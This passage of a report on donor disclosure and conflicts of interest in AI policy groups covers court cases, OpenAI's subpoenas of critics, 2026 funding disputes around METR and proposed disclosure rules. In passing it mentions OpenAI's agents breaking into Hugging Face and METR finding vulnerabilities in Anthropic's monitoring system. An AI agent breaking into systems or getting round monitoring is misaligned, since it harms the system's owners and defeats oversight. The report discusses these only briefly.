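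Staff also deal with the same groups repeatedly, and can stop calling one that has misled them. Sah and colleagues cite other researchers' experiments in which penalties, or reputations built over repeated dealings, reduced bias in advice after disclosure. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, are more doubtful about the favourable laboratory results, arguing that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. An aide who reads a brief on AI risk usually cannot tell whether the writer is lying, sincerely biased or right.

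Reputation also depends on people learning how the advice turned out. An aide can check within an hour whether a brief describes a bill correctly, but nobody can check before the vote whether a forecast about AI systems in 2035 is right. Even quick feedback may not be enough, since participants in the coin experiment learned the true values during the last three rounds and the estimators did no better than before, although three rounds is a short time to learn. Repeated dealings will probably do more to keep AI policy groups honest about the text of a bill than about the probability of a catastrophe.

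The pressure to comply probably matters little for someone reading a brief alone. It could matter more in an office that hosts a placed fellow, because colleagues see the fellow every day and may not want to seem ungrateful or suspicious. The fellow's position is only loosely comparable to that of the lottery advisers, who gained directly from one choice, since a Horizon fellow's salary does not depend on how a senator votes. If the pressure exists, the experiments suggest that staff should learn about the funding from a form or the ethics office instead of from the fellow in person.

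Moral licensing may also be weaker in AI policy. The advisers in the dot experiments knew the right answer and could feel guilty about giving a wrong one, whereas most people who write about AI risk, on either side, appear to believe what they write. Policy groups also choose their funders. When Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to accept a conflict of interest, those who accepted it did not give significantly worse advice if they had to disclose it, although only 48 advisers accepted. Strategic exaggeration seems more likely to carry over to AI policy, since a group that expects sceptical readers has a reason to overstate its case even if it believes in the policy.

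Whether disclosure deters advisers from taking money depends on what they would lose by refusing it. A researcher can refuse a consulting fee from Google and keep their job, but Epoch AI could not easily replace Coefficient Giving's money. Disclosure is therefore more likely to discourage personal ties and small payments than to change who funds the field, which is similar to how publicity affected doctors.

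In their study of AI research papers, Hagendorff and Meding considered the evidence that disclosure can have perverse effects and still recommended that conferences require transparency statements. Sah and colleagues do not oppose disclosure, but they would prefer to eliminate conflicts where possible and to make unbiased advice easier to get, which in AI policy would mean paying for experts who do not depend on developers or their investors.

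The peer reviewers are probably the closest match to experienced congressional staff, because they were professionals judging real documents in their own field. If staff behave like them, a line naming the funder of an AI brief will have little effect unless someone also explains what the funder stands to gain. Researchers could test this directly, and fairly simply, by giving staff the same AI briefs with different funding statements. The briefs would include some claims already known to be true or false, and researchers would measure how much staff trusted the writer, which claims they believed and how many of those claims were true.

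## What does disclosure cost, and when is secrecy defensible?

The experiments on disclosure measured its effects on advisers and the people they advise. They did not measure its effects on donors, who may lose a job or receive threats once their names are public, or on organisations, whose critics can use a donor list against them. American courts have weighed the harm to donors since the 1950s, mostly in cases where a state demanded names.

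### What the Supreme Court protected

In 1956, two years after the Supreme Court ruled against segregated schools, Alabama tried to expel the NAACP, a civil rights organisation. The state accused it of failing to register as an out-of-state corporation and demanded its records. According to Middle Tennessee State University's encyclopedia of the First Amendment, the NAACP handed over its charter and the names of its officers and staff, but not its lists of ordinary members. An Alabama court fined it for contempt.

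In *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), the Supreme Court threw out the fine Alabama had imposed on the NAACP for withholding its membership list. Members whose names had been revealed before had lost jobs and faced threats, so giving the state a list would deter people from joining. Alabama said it needed the names to learn whether the NAACP was doing business there, which the NAACP had already admitted. The Court did not promise every group the same protection, and it left standing a 1928 decision that let New York demand the Ku Klux Klan's membership list because the Klan used violence and intimidation.

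In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled six to three for two conservative nonprofits that had refused to give their donor lists to California's attorney general. The state required charities to report the name and address of anyone who had given them more than $5,000 in a year. A disclosure rule of this kind must serve an important government interest and be narrowly tailored to it, as the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Invalidates California Donor Disclosure Rule on First Amendment Grounds* (2021) explains. California wanted the lists to investigate fraud, but the trial court had found that it rarely used them for that. The state had also promised to keep the lists confidential, but the attorney general's office had mistakenly put many of them online, according to Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Americans for Prosperity Foundation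 v. Bonta* (2021).

The NAACP had shown that its own members were in danger, but the *Bonta* majority struck down California's rule for all charities, including those whose donors would not have minded disclosure. In a dissent quoted by Courthouse News, Justice Sonia Sotomayor objected that the ruling made it irrelevant whether "a single individual risks experiencing a single reprisal". She also suggested that the decision could affect other disclosure rules, including those on campaign contributions, according to SCOTUSblog's *Divided court invalidates California donor-disclosure rules* (2021).

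Steptoe's *Supreme Court Strikes Down California Donor Disclosure Rules for Charities* points out that *Bonta* did not change what nonprofits report to the IRS, but that reporting had already shrunk. Since 2020, most nonprofits other than 501(c)(3)s have not had to name their donors even to the IRS, according to the Institute for Free Speech (2021), which campaigns for donor privacy. So the agency does not routinely learn who funds 501(c)(4)s such as Public First Action and Build American AI.

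Both cases limit what a government can force a group to disclose, but they don't settle what an AI policy group should disclose voluntarily. A think tank can still tell donors in advance that it will publish their names, and donors who object can give elsewhere. The Court also had no reason to consider people who rely on a group's advice. AI think tanks routinely ask legislators to trust their judgement on technical questions, which the NAACP was not asking of Alabama. A think tank may have a constitutional right to withhold its donors' names, but legislators are free to trust it less for doing so.

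### OpenAI's subpoenas

Private companies involved in a lawsuit can also demand donors' names. On 19 August 2025, a man came to Tyler Johnston's home with a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence, from OpenAI. Johnston is the founder and only employee of the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies and had published a 50-page report on OpenAI (Field, 2025, *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*).

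That year, OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). The subpoenas were part of its legal battle with Elon Musk, a co-founder who had since started a rival developer, and OpenAI suggested that the nonprofits had some connection to him. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the aim was to uncover conflicts of interest or ties to competitors. He also said that Encode, a group that campaigns for AI rules, had sided with Musk early in the dispute, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*. Ann O'Leary, an attorney for OpenAI, gave much the same reason for the subpoenas in The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*.

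It was fair to ask who funded the groups, because legislators would have wanted to know if the owner of a rival company had been secretly paying OpenAI's critics. Nathan Calvin of Encode came close to accepting this in a statement that Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI #15*. Calvin wrote that Musk did not fund Encode and had never spoken to it, but that if OpenAI had asked only about Musk and funders, "maybe you could argue it was in good faith". He objected because OpenAI also sent a sheriff's deputy to serve him personally and demanded his private messages about SB 53, a California bill on transparency and whistleblowers at large AI companies. Johnston said that OpenAI wanted his communications with journalists and lawmakers too.

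Kwon replied that sending a deputy was standard procedure and that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53, only submitted comments on harmonising it with other standards. Neither point explains why the demands were so broad. A campaigner's messages to a legislator about a bill reveal little about who pays the campaigner, but they do reveal strategy and the names of people who spoke in confidence. A one-person nonprofit also has to find a lawyer before it can object.

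Some recipients had their own reasons to criticise OpenAI. The San Francisco Foundation, a grantmaker, told NBC News that it did so because OpenAI had built up its assets for a charitable purpose. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* lists the subpoenas among the things that have unsettled nonprofit leaders about the OpenAI Foundation. Some of those leaders may want funding from the foundation, which gives them another reason to keep quiet.

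A public donor list would have answered OpenAI's legitimate question with almost no downside. It would also have made its broader demands harder to defend, though OpenAI could still have claimed that the list was incomplete. The same reasoning applies to groups that oppose strict AI rules. Build American AI, for example, does not publish the information about its funders that OpenAI went to court to get from OpenAI's critics.

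### Government inquiries

In September 2026, two House Republicans, Jason Smith and John Moolenaar, urged the IRS to investigate money linked to China behind the opposition to AI data centres. *China 'throwing gasoline on the fire' in AI data centers race* (Nomani and Mizell, 2026) reports that they allege the Chinese Communist Party is using tax-exempt organisations to run an influence campaign against the centres. Their request is not a finding, and it concerns campaigns against data centres more than work on AI safety. It would be important for the public to know about foreign government money, but an inquiry that treated all opponents as suspects could also frighten off people who had given $50 to stop a data centre near their home.

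A week later, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI labs. It also plans to request information from METR, according to *FTC probe into OpenAI and Anthropic could force executives to testify* (Constantin, 2026). The FTC is examining whether the companies broke the law in exposing consumers to risk, and officials have not described the investigation as an inquiry into anyone's donors. METR is an unusual subject for such an investigation because it is "a prominent safety watchdog", as *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) describes it. Depending on what the FTC asks for, METR may have to decide how to protect information that companies and donors gave it in confidence.

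### How critics use what groups disclose

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a thread on X warning about AI. The thread has had more than 173 million views. Within days, critics of AI safety were publishing research into who funds the field.

The commentator Kevin Bass posted what he called an audit of Anthropic's finances and asked Congress to investigate. Bass (2026) wrote that Good Ventures holds Anthropic stock whose value rose from $500 million to more than $7.7 billion in about 16 months. He argued that METR could not judge Anthropic independently, because METR's funders would suffer if Anthropic failed. Moskovitz and Tuna's spokesman had declined to name the nonprofit that received their Anthropic shares, so Bass was claiming to know something the couple had not disclosed. If he is right, the groups that Good Ventures supports have a large indirect exposure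 to Anthropic, and he was useful in pointing this out. But he also wrote that METR is "on Anthropic's payroll", which does not follow, because METR takes no money from AI companies and Anthropic cannot cancel another funder's grant.

In the same week, Crozier's *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (2026) made a similar connection in the Washington Examiner. The Foundation for Freedom Online, a group that campaigns against online censorship, then published *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026). It describes a self-reinforcing system in which safety organisations publicise alarming incidents, philanthropists subsidise journalists who cover them, and the resulting fear increases demand for evaluators and regulators. The article also objects that investors in AI labs support the institutions that assess those labs.

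Johnston, whom OpenAI had subpoenaed the year before, responded to the critics with his own investigation, *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (2026). He collected more than 10,000 posts on X and sorted them into nine lines of attack, all of which became much more common after Coxon resigned. Many of the most active accounts had ties to the White House, Andreessen Horowitz, Leading the Future or Innovation Council Action. Others had no known ties to the industry, and a few were on the left. Johnston concedes that AI safety groups are well funded and deserve scepticism, but argues that the critics' accusation applies equally to the critics themselves.

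His evidence for a coordinated campaign is suggestive at best. He looked for accounts promoting the attacks and did not compare them with a similar sample of accounts defending AI safety. A sudden rise in criticism after a thread with 173 million views could easily happen without coordination.

Readers can't tell from either article's byline who pays the author. *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* is credited to "FFO Staff", and the foundation's donation link leads to a page in the name of the Institute for Citizen-Focused Service, which doesn't reveal who the donors are. Johnston signed his article, which appeared in Model Republic, a publication of the Midas Project. He heads the Midas Project, which calls for stricter oversight of AI companies, so he had a personal stake in the dispute.

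Critics usually find it easier to attack groups that disclose. Coefficient Giving published its $36 million grant to Redwood Research, and the amount appeared in the headline of Stan's TNW article about Redwood's part in the Hugging Face investigation. The other side is exposed too: Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, can list what Andreessen, Horowitz and the Brockmans gave to Leading the Future because the super PAC had to report it.

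When groups disclose little, their critics have to guess. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* reported in November 2026 that more than 80 influencers on X had "likely" been paid to promote articles that mostly favoured the AI industry. Few of the posts mentioned a sponsor. One post carried an advertisement label and named Build American AI, and this disclosure gave the investigators one of their clearest leads.

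This gives each group a reason to stay silent, even if disclosure by all of them would leave everyone better informed. But silence is also risky, because the discovery of a hidden tie can do more damage than the tie itself. Epoch AI, for example, would probably have faced less criticism over FrontierMath if it had announced OpenAI's sponsorship at the start.

### When the funder matters to a claim

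The genetic fallacy is the mistake of accepting or rejecting a claim only because of where it came from. People who complain about attacks on their funding often accuse their critics of it. Sometimes they are right, but when the audience can't check a claim for themselves, knowing who funded it can help them judge how much to trust it.

An invented example shows how much difference a tie can make. A legislator who cannot test a model thinks it is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and reads an evaluator's verdict. The evaluator might have no tie to the developer, or it might have donors who own the developer's shares and be more reluctant to call the model unsafe.

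| | Evaluator without a tie | Evaluator with a tie |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of reporting "safe" if the model is safe | 90% | 95% |
| Chance of reporting "safe" if it is unsafe | 20% | 60% |
| Chance that the model is safe after a "safe" report | 82% | 61% |
| Chance that it is unsafe after an "unsafe" report | 89% | 89% |

The third row is the first divided by the sum of the first two. For the evaluator with a tie, that is 95 ÷ (95 + 60), or 61 per cent. The tie makes a reassuring report much less convincing, but an alarming report from the same evaluator is as convincing as one from its rival. Both results depend on the invented percentages, but the general point does not. Testimony against a witness's interest loses little or no credibility because of that interest.

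METR's discovery of vulnerabilities in Anthropic's monitoring system looks like testimony of this kind. Bass answers that alarming reports also help Anthropic, by creating hype and demand for regulation that would protect it. That is possible, and would be a reason to discount METR's warnings if true. But if reassurance and alarm both serve Anthropic, nothing METR could publish would count against his theory. He could test it by comparing METR's findings with those of an evaluator that depends on neither Good Ventures nor Anthropic, such as a government institute that has tested the same models.

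The table becomes irrelevant once people can check a claim for themselves. If a computer has verified every step of a proof, it makes no difference who paid the mathematician. Anyone can compare Epoch's public data on AI models with the original sources, but outsiders have to take its FrontierMath scores largely on trust, because most of the problems are private. An organisation's funding can therefore matter a great deal for some of its work and hardly at all for other work.

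Even a correct dataset can mislead if the funder influenced what went into it, much as a rigorous drug trial can still favour its sponsor. For work that anyone can check, knowing the funder can help a reader work out what might be missing, but it does not show that anything in the work is false. Legislators who have no time to check a dataset can ask whether someone without the same funder has checked it.

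By this standard, *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* mixes good points with irrelevant ones. Investors' support for evaluators matters because readers cannot repeat most evaluations. The article also objects that METR's chief executive has argued for open borders, which has no bearing on whether OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. It also criticises Aviv Ovadya, who advised an OpenAI programme on public participation in AI rules and had earlier proposed ways to restrict Donald Trump's posts on Facebook. Those proposals could reasonably affect how far a reader trusts him on chatbots and political speech, but not on whether a model is dangerous. Finally, the article notes that METR works with RAND, which gets most of its money from the federal government. For this to be relevant, the article would have to explain what result the government wanted and how its money made that result more likely.

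Johnston's evidence has the same limits. Industry ties among METR's critics do not show that the critics are wrong about its funders, since anyone can check that claim by looking for the grants. The ties matter more if the critics claim to speak for ordinary Americans, because the audience then needs to know who organised the posts.

### Whose privacy?

Secrecy is easiest to defend when publishing a tie could seriously harm someone and the tie is too small to affect how readers judge the work. Publishing it is more important when readers must rely on the work and the donor could influence it. In cases between these, a trusted third party, such as an ethics office, can learn about the tie and keep it confidential. This works only if the third party can keep a secret and will act on what it learns. In *Bonta*, California's attorney general had leaked the donor lists and barely used them.

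Small donors have the best case for secrecy. If an engineer at Google gives $200 to PauseAI US, the money will not change what the group says, but the engineer's manager might resent it. The group can publish the total it receives from small donors without naming any of them. If 5,000 employees of the same developer each gave $200, the group should disclose the $1 million total and the employer, but it still wouldn't need to name the donors.

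Disclosing a staff member's relationship usually exposes a third party as well. A grant investigator's partner may work at Anthropic and never have chosen a public role, and Open Philanthropy gave privacy as a reason when it stopped publishing such ties in 2017. If the investigator tells the legal team and stays out of grants that affect Anthropic, outsiders lose little by not knowing. Recusal works less well for the head of the organisation, but even then it is enough to publish that the chief executive is married to an executive at a developer, without details of the relationship.

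A billionaire can have good reasons to want privacy, including threats, constant requests for money and political retaliation. A donor whose companies depend on federal contracts can reasonably fear retaliation in 2026 since, according to Johnston, the White House has promoted attacks on effective altruism. But a billionaire who provides 60 per cent of a think tank's budget has much more power over it than any ordinary member had over the NAACP, so the donor's name is one of the most useful things a reader could learn. A think tank can withhold a home address or delay an announcement while a specific threat lasts, but the wish to avoid criticism does not justify secrecy. The same applies to the larger unnamed donors to Public First Action, even if some of them work for AI companies.

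Anonymity could protect a think tank's independence if the think tank did not know who its donors were, because its staff could not try to please them. But a donor-advised fund can hide a donor's identity from readers while the think tank still knows it.

**A company** has the weakest case for secrecy, because it has no personal privacy to protect and no job to lose. It can usually protect commercial secrets, such as the existence of an unreleased model, without hiding that it paid for research. OpenAI could have let Epoch AI name it as FrontierMath's sponsor in November 2024 without revealing anything about o3. A company may also worry that people will trust the research less if they know who paid for it, but that is a reason for the researchers to disclose the funding.

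## Which disclosure rules would tell readers what they need to know?

A congressional aide reading an advocacy group's brief on AI liability needs to know who funds the group, how much of its budget each donor supplies, what the donors stand to gain, and whether the brief's author has a stake in the outcome. Journalists, legislators and people in the field have proposed rules that would give readers some of this information, but most of these rules have not been adopted.

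### Proposals from the field and the press

*EA Structural Reforms*, an unsigned list sent to effective altruist funders, asks every institution in the movement to list its funding sources on its website. Groups do this unevenly, and Epoch AI's *Our funding* is far more detailed than METR's list. *EA Structural Reforms* also asks grantmakers to report conflicts of interest in detail, but Coefficient Giving still keeps its investigators' lists of relationships private.

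Jeff Kaufman, now at SecureBio, made a more modest request in his blog post *Make CoI Policies Public* (jefftk, 2023). He asked organisations to publish their existing conflict-of-interest policies, as the Hewlett, Carnegie and Gates foundations do, so that anyone worried about a decision could check which rules should have applied. Coefficient Giving now publishes a summary of its policy, and METR publishes its own. But readers can't tell from a policy that names no ties whether an organisation has a conflict, only how it would handle one. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) goes further in *Conflict of interest*, an undated page, by disclosing that the chair of its advisers, Allan Dafoe, also had a senior job at DeepMind.

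METR also promises to remove conflicts of interest where it can and to disclose the rest in its reports on companies. A report is a better place for this than a donor page, which people who cite the report may never visit.

In April 2026 Transformer called on AI safety super PACs to be more open about their funding. Public First Action, which supplies much of their money, declined to comment on its donors as a general policy. Transformer was less critical of Build American AI and Innovation Council Action, arguing that issue advocacy needs less transparency than election spending. That seems too generous, since an aide who reads an issue group's claims about a bill has just as much reason to ask who paid for them.

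### Bills in Congress

Legislators have concentrated on foreign money. A bill from Representative Lance Gooden, a Texas Republican, would require charities, including think tanks, to name foreign governments and political parties that give them more than $10,000. The Treasury would publish the names and totals in a searchable database, according to the Washington Examiner's *Lance Gooden sponsors bill demanding transparency in think tanks funded by China*. His office described the bill as a reintroduction in *Gooden Introduces Bill to Expose Foreign Influence in U.S. Think Tanks, Nonprofits*, so this is at least his second attempt.

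On 22 July 2026 the House Ways and Means Committee, which handles tax law, advanced three more bills that could affect AI policy groups, according to EY's *House Ways and Means Committee advances legislation on exempt-organization transparency* (2026). The Foreign Funding Transparency Act would require nonprofits with at least $200,000 in annual receipts or $500,000 in assets to report their total foreign contributions, with separate figures for each "country of concern", but not the donors' names. The committee sent this bill to the full House on 27 August, according to the printed text of U.S. Congress' *Foreign Funding Transparency Act* (2026).

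Jaan Tallinn is Estonian, so a personal gift from him would count towards a group's foreign total. But the $600,000 he gave Epoch AI in 2025 went through a donor-advised fund. The bill would attribute an organisation's gift to the country where the organisation was set up, so a gift from an American fund might not count as foreign.

The Stopping Foreign Influence in Elections Act would penalise a nonprofit that gives to a political committee or a 501(c)(4) within two years of accepting money from a foreign national. The penalty would be twice the gift, plus further taxes. As EY describes the bill, it has no minimum for the foreign donation, so $50 from a British engineer could apparently make it very expensive for Public First Action to fund its super PACs. The bill would restrict political giving without revealing who the American donors are.

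The Fiscal Sponsorship Transparency Act deals with projects that operate under another charity's legal status. For example, the think tank Rethink Priorities sponsors the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), according to IAPS's *Governance*. If the bill covered this arrangement, Rethink Priorities would have to report the money it made available to IAPS, what the money paid for and who was in charge, but not who had donated it.

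None of these bills would help the aide with the liability brief much, because Good Ventures, Anthropic, OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz are all American. A think tank could get its whole budget from any one of them without having to disclose it.

### Five recommendations to the UN panel

The most complete proposal concerns the UN's scientific panel on AI. In their July critique, Tucker and colleagues recommended that:

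1. the panel publish its method for weighing evidence, choosing priorities and settling disagreements;
2. it publish meeting summaries, the evidence it receives and its replies to experts' comments;
3. it present competing positions where members disagree, and state how confident it is in each claim;
4. the panel's members declare their interests publicly, the panel disclose every donor with amounts and conditions, and a standing committee manage conflicts, with rules on recusal and attention to balance among authors;
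5. donors pay into a pooled or protected fund instead of earmarking their gifts, and the panel's scientific work be kept separate from its secretariat, which sits in a UN office with policy goals of its own.

The panel could act on the first three by itself, but the last two depend on the UN's member states and Secretariat. The fourth seems to exist only in part so far, because panel members have declared their interests to the UN but not to the public.

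Some panel members have strong views about which AI risks matter most, and financial disclosure cannot show how those views affect the panel's work. The recommendations on method and disagreement would help, because readers can judge that effect only by seeing what the panel considered and rejected. The pooled fund would stop a government from paying for a particular chapter, but the panel would still depend on the fund's contributors.

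Tucker and colleagues disclose that the European Union and the Wallenberg Foundation fund their lab, but do not give amounts. This falls short of what they ask of the panel, although an opinion article needs less scrutiny than a UN report.

### Choices within a rule

A funding amount means little without the group's budget, so a disclosure should give the amount and the share of the group's income it represents. The disclosure should also list any conditions, such as a funder's right to read drafts, remove findings, own the data or limit how the group spends the money. If Anthropic's first announcement of its gift to Public First Action had included a line on conditions, reporters would not have assumed for two months that the money could pay for election advertising. Funding shares and relationships vary between authors, so they should appear in each publication as well as on a general funding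 page.

Existing thresholds for naming donors range from $10,000 in Gooden's bill to $70,000 at Epoch AI and $100,000 at RAND. A $100,000 gift is only 2 per cent of income for a think tank that receives $5 million a year, but a $70,000 gift is 35 per cent for a group that receives $200,000, and a $100,000 threshold would let that donor go unnamed. One solution is to set the threshold at a fixed sum or a percentage of income, whichever is lower. If the limits were $50,000 and 5 per cent, the small group would have to name anyone who gave $10,000 or more.

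Three years is a reasonable disclosure period for past grants, fees and jobs, because medical journals and the NeurIPS conference already use it. Unsold shares should be disclosed however long ago they were acquired, because a fellow who left an AI developer five years ago and kept the stock still gains when the price rises.

The rule should require groups to name whoever chose to make a gift, even when the money passes through an intermediary. RAND names Coefficient as the adviser behind a gift from the National Philanthropic Trust, and Epoch lists $200,000 under Leopold Aschenbrenner's name although the money came through Manifund, an online grants platform. Advisers who choose the recipients should count as donors, since a group that wants another grant has to please whoever recommends it. When a group doesn't know who is behind a gift, it should say so. The foreign funding bills set a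 sensible standard for mistakes by letting a group rely on what a donor tells it unless it knows, or should know, that the information is false.

A disclosure form leaves less to the author's judgement if it asks separately about grants, shares, jobs and relatives than if it asks about "conflicts". In *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) found several papers whose authors disclosed company funding and then declared no competing interests. They suspect that such authors consider the ties irrelevant and are not trying to hide anything.

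Disclosures also have to be timely. Nonprofits' tax returns can appear more than a year after a gift, whereas Epoch's page already lists payments from October 2026. A group could update its list within 30 days of any gift above the threshold and put the current figures on each new brief.

Someone also has to check the disclosures. The easiest method is for donors and recipients both to publish, so that anyone can compare the two lists, as Senate staff did with drug companies and medical schools in 2008. Bak-Coleman and colleagues tried a rough version of this and found more than a thousand people on Meta's research blog who had received its funding or fellowships, but only 472 publications by independent academics that acknowledged the company. The gap shows where an auditor could start, but it doesn't measure how many researchers failed to disclose, because one figure counts people and the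 other counts publications. Bak-Coleman and colleagues also suggest that journals share a database of researchers' interests, which would help prevent honest mistakes as well.

### One think tank under three rules

A hypothetical think tank has a budget of $5 million. Hale, an early investor in a company called Developer A, supplies $3 million of it through a donor-advised fund at Tarnbrook Charitable. One of the think tank's fellows used to work for Developer A and still owns about $400,000 of its shares. The director is married to an engineer at Developer A. The fellow writes a brief advising Congress not to make developers liable for harm their models cause, and the director approves it.

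Under a rule that requires only a list of donors, the think tank could write:

> Our supporters include Tarnbrook Charitable, the Wexcombe Foundation and many individuals.

An itemised rule would require much more:

> Our budget this year is $5 million. Hale gave $3 million (60 per cent) through Tarnbrook Charitable for general support, with no right to see or change our publications. Hale owns shares in Developer A. The Wexcombe Foundation gave $1.2 million (24 per cent) for research on AI and jobs, on the same terms. Forty donors, who each gave less than $50,000, supplied the other $800,000. This brief's author worked for Developer A until 2024 and owns between $250,000 and $500,000 of its shares. The director, who approved the brief, is married to an employee of Developer A.

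If the rule also required recusal, the think tank would have to give the work to someone else. The funding paragraph would stay the same, but the second paragraph would change:

> This brief's author has no financial interest in any AI developer. Our director is married to an employee of Developer A, and one of our fellows owns its shares. Neither the director nor the fellow took part in commissioning, writing or approving the brief. Our board chair approved it. A law professor who receives no money from Hale reviewed the draft, and her comments are on our website.

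| What the aide wants to know | List of donors | Itemised rule | Itemised rule with recusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who supplies most of the money? | Unclear | Hale, 60 per cent | Hale, 60 per cent |
| Could liability cost the main donor money? | Unclear | Yes, through shares | Yes, through shares |
| Could it cost the author money? | Unclear | Yes, $12,500 to $25,000 if the shares fell by 5 per cent | No |
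| Could the director's marriage have affected the brief? | Unclear | Yes | Only indirectly |
| Did an outsider check the argument? | Unclear | Unclear | Yes |

The donor list is accurate but practically useless to the aide. The itemised statement shows that the brief's conclusion suits the donor, the author and the director's family, which is a good reason to look for the opposing case. The sentence about Hale's shares may be the most useful, because the aide could not tell from the name alone what Hale stands to gain.

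Recusal addresses the fellow's and the director's conflicts, but not the conflict created by Hale's $3 million, which everyone at the think tank depends on. It also removes the fellow, who knows most about how Developer A works. The think tank could recover some of that knowledge by letting the fellow answer the author's factual questions in writing and publishing the answers. The chair of the board approves the brief, rather than a deputy director, because a deputy would still report to the director.

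### Caps, refusals and other stronger measures

A cap limits how much of a group's income may come from one source. *EA Structural Reforms* proposes something similar, asking each effective altruist institution to halve its reliance on the movement's money within five years. Each institution would then have to convince outsiders that its work was good. If Hale's think tank adopted a 40 per cent cap and found no new donors, it could accept only $1.33 million from Hale, and its budget would shrink by a third. To keep Hale's full $3 million, it would have to raise another $2.5 million elsewhere. A new group with only one willing donor would have to close, so a cap is better suited to established groups that have several years to prepare. A cap also has to count everything that one donor gives through different funds.

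Refusing developers' money is already fairly common, though the rules vary. IAPS takes no money from for-profit organisations, but it accepts individual donors, and its rule as written would not exclude an engineer who donated Anthropic shares. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, refuses only "primary funding" from companies and governments (*Our funding*), so a company could apparently still be a minor donor.

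METR used to accept some gifts from developers' employees. In an earlier appeal for donations, Barnes wrote that it was open to them if the donors were not senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of its funding. METR now refuses them all. The new rule is easier to defend but increasingly expensive, because much of the field's new funding is likely to come from developers' shares.

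Pooled funds put a manager between donors and the groups they support. According to the European AI & Society Fund's *18 funding partners pledge €10million to redirect AI*, 18 funders pledged €10 million through one such fund, an average of about €560,000 each. A grantee would find it hard to please all 18 and has less reason to try. *Incoming money integrity and collective action problems*, a forum post about expected gifts from Anthropic's staff, adds a practical argument for pooling. If hundreds of groups approached each employee directly, they would waste a lot of time, and some would be tempted to mislead donors about their plans.

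A commenter on the post objected that there are few funds, that the AI funds coordinate closely, and that relying on them gives a few dozen people most of the power. Pooling does make recipients depend on a fund manager instead of a donor, and it can hide the donors from readers. A pooled fund should therefore publish its contributors and the share each gave, as a think tank would.

A blind fund would also hide the donors from the group that receives the money, but outsiders couldn't confirm that the staff didn't know who the donors were. The group couldn't check whether a donor was under sanctions or had a stake in an AI developer, so someone else would have to.

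Divestment would end the fellow's financial interest in Developer A. But shares in a private company can be hard to sell, and staff may have to wait months even after a listing, as many at Anthropic must. A think tank could ask new fellows to sell by a fixed date and keep them away from affected work until then. The rule would deter some candidates, because selling means giving up any later gains. Divestment would not solve the director's problem, since the engineer would still work for Developer A.

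Public funding lets researchers avoid depending on either developers or philanthropists. Bak-Coleman and colleagues want governments to pay for more independent research on technology companies. They point out that Meta spent $43.8 billion on research and development in 2024, while US federal grants for studying misinformation totaled $267 million over four years. Most of Meta's money presumably went into building products, so the comparison exaggerates the imbalance in research on those products' effects. But public money can disappear quickly when politics changes. Bak-Coleman and colleagues report that the US government has been cutting its support for social media research.

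METR already has some public funding, including support from the UK's AI Security Institute and a small contract with the European AI Office. Governments have their own interests, and may want to attract AI companies or look tough on them. But these interests differ from those of Anthropic's shareholders, so a mix of public and private money would leave METR less exposed to either.

### Who could enforce a voluntary rule?

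Funders could act fastest, by writing disclosure into their grant agreements. An agreement could require the recipient to publish the grant's amount, purpose and conditions within 30 days, and to name the funder even if the money came through a donor-advised fund. Coefficient Giving alone could apply this rule to much of the AI safety field, and Leading the Future could ask the same of Build American AI. Even a funder with conflicts of interest could reasonably enforce the rule, because it would give the funder no say over the recipient's conclusions and outsiders could check whether it was being enforced.

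Bak-Coleman and colleagues suggest that journals repeatedly prompt authors to disclose their ties during submission, make retraction mandatory if they still fail to do so, and remove reviewers who fail to disclose from the reviewer pool. Philosophers are having a similar debate. A guest post on Daily Nous, *Time for Philosophy's COI Policies to Grow Up*, points out that biomedical researchers commonly disclose funding in journals, societies and individual talks, while philosophers have almost no such norms. *Philosophy's Alignment Problem*, a reply by a philosopher who is enthusiastic about AI and takes no industry money, accepts the need for disclosure but says a correction may be enough when an author fails to disclose.

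A correction seems right for most omissions, because a missing line about funding does not make the data wrong. Retraction would be appropriate if authors lied when a journal asked them directly about their funding. Journals cannot correct or retract the many AI policy papers that think tanks publish themselves.

Congressional offices have more power over those papers because they are the intended readers. An office could ask every group that sends it a brief who supplies more than 10 per cent of its budget, and whether the author or the director has a tie to a developer. It could ask a fellowship programme the same questions before accepting a fellow, which would meet much of Skaggs's demand for full disclosure. The answers would also show where a narrow version of Stretton's recusal rule should apply. Offices could do all this without a new law. Those short of experts may be reluctant to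 annoy the people who help them, but a well-run group could answer in a few minutes.

News outlets could make disclosure routine. Bak-Coleman and colleagues want technology journalists to ask scientists whether they have received industry funding or resources, and reporters could easily add a question about philanthropic money. The answer often fits in a clause. A reporter could describe METR, for instance, as a nonprofit that takes no money from AI companies but uses their models for free. Some outlets that cover AI depend on the same donors as the groups they write about, and they could disclose such funding beside articles it could have affected, as Transformer and Tech Policy Press have done.
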